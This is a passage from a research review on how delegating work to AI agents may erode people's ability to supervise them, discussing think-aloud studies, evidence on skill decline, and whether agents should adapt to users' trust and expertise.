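People's ability to question an agent may also change as they use it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026) argues that continued use of agents erodes the skills people need to supervise them. Supervising a task requires knowledge that people maintain partly by doing the task themselves. If an agent does it, they get less practice and become less able to notice when the agent goes wrong. The paper cites evidence that sustained AI use reduces vigilance and critical thinking, and warns that beginners may never develop expertise in tasks they always delegate.

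*Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (August 2026) raises the same concern in a classification of workplace risk scenarios. Of these, 1,420 (17%) describe workers who stop questioning, checking or independently judging an agent's output. The scenarios describe what could go wrong, so the percentage does not measure how often it does.

The think-aloud study by Ma and colleagues provides some support for the claim that oversight needs expertise. Only two participants showed that they had noticed or avoided label leakage, and both were data scientists. But the researchers observed each person for about two hours, which is far too short to show a skill declining. Their results are a better fit for the concern that beginners will fail to learn than for the concern that experts will lose their skills. Novices who delegated a whole task could explain little of it afterwards, so they probably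 learned little from it.

The August paper's evidence for decline includes a study that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The lower connectivity may only reflect that they were doing less of the writing at the time. To show that a skill has declined, researchers would need to test how well people work without AI before and after months of using it, and compare them with similar people who kept doing the work themselves.

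People miss errors when they review work without AI, too. Ma and colleagues also had participants review a flawed notebook unaided. Most caught errors plainly visible in the text, such as the exclusion of people who had not adopted a tool, but nobody noticed that the notebook discussed what a negative correlation would mean when the reported correlations were almost zero. In the Anthropic trial, serious flaws were also much more common without AI. The erosion argument is plausible, particularly for people who are still learning, but the size of the effect is unknown, and the loss has to be weighed against the errors that agents prevent.

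### Whether the agents adapted to individual users

None of the agents or displays in these experiments estimated a user's trust or expertise and changed its behaviour in response. In the Anthropic trial, a coin flip determined the agent's position, regardless of the participant. In the Washington experiment, the researchers decided how many analyses each person saw. Sidecar fitted its suggestions to the task and conversation but was not designed to estimate how much a person trusted the agent. He and colleagues recommend fitting people's involvement to the task and the user, but their experiment did not do this.

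Ma and colleagues propose an agent that infers someone's expertise from how they work. It could show novices the decisions they are skipping, or suggest the next question an expert would ask. Ma and colleagues consider trust harder to infer, because people who distrust an agent may still have to depend on it. One designer with very low trust said, "I feel uncomfortable asking AI to do it. But I need to." An agent that tracked only behaviour might have mistaken this reliance for trust.

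An agent can also misjudge expertise. The expert who handed everything to subagents would have looked like a novice. That mistake might do little harm, because the expert, like a novice, had not examined the result and could have used the same reminder. An agent may therefore only need to track which important decisions a person has not looked at, without classifying the person.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues make a related case for showing people the alternatives. Users can then apply what they know about their own circumstances, without the agent having to collect information about them. However, considering the alternatives takes everyone extra time and effort, including people who would have questioned the result anyway.
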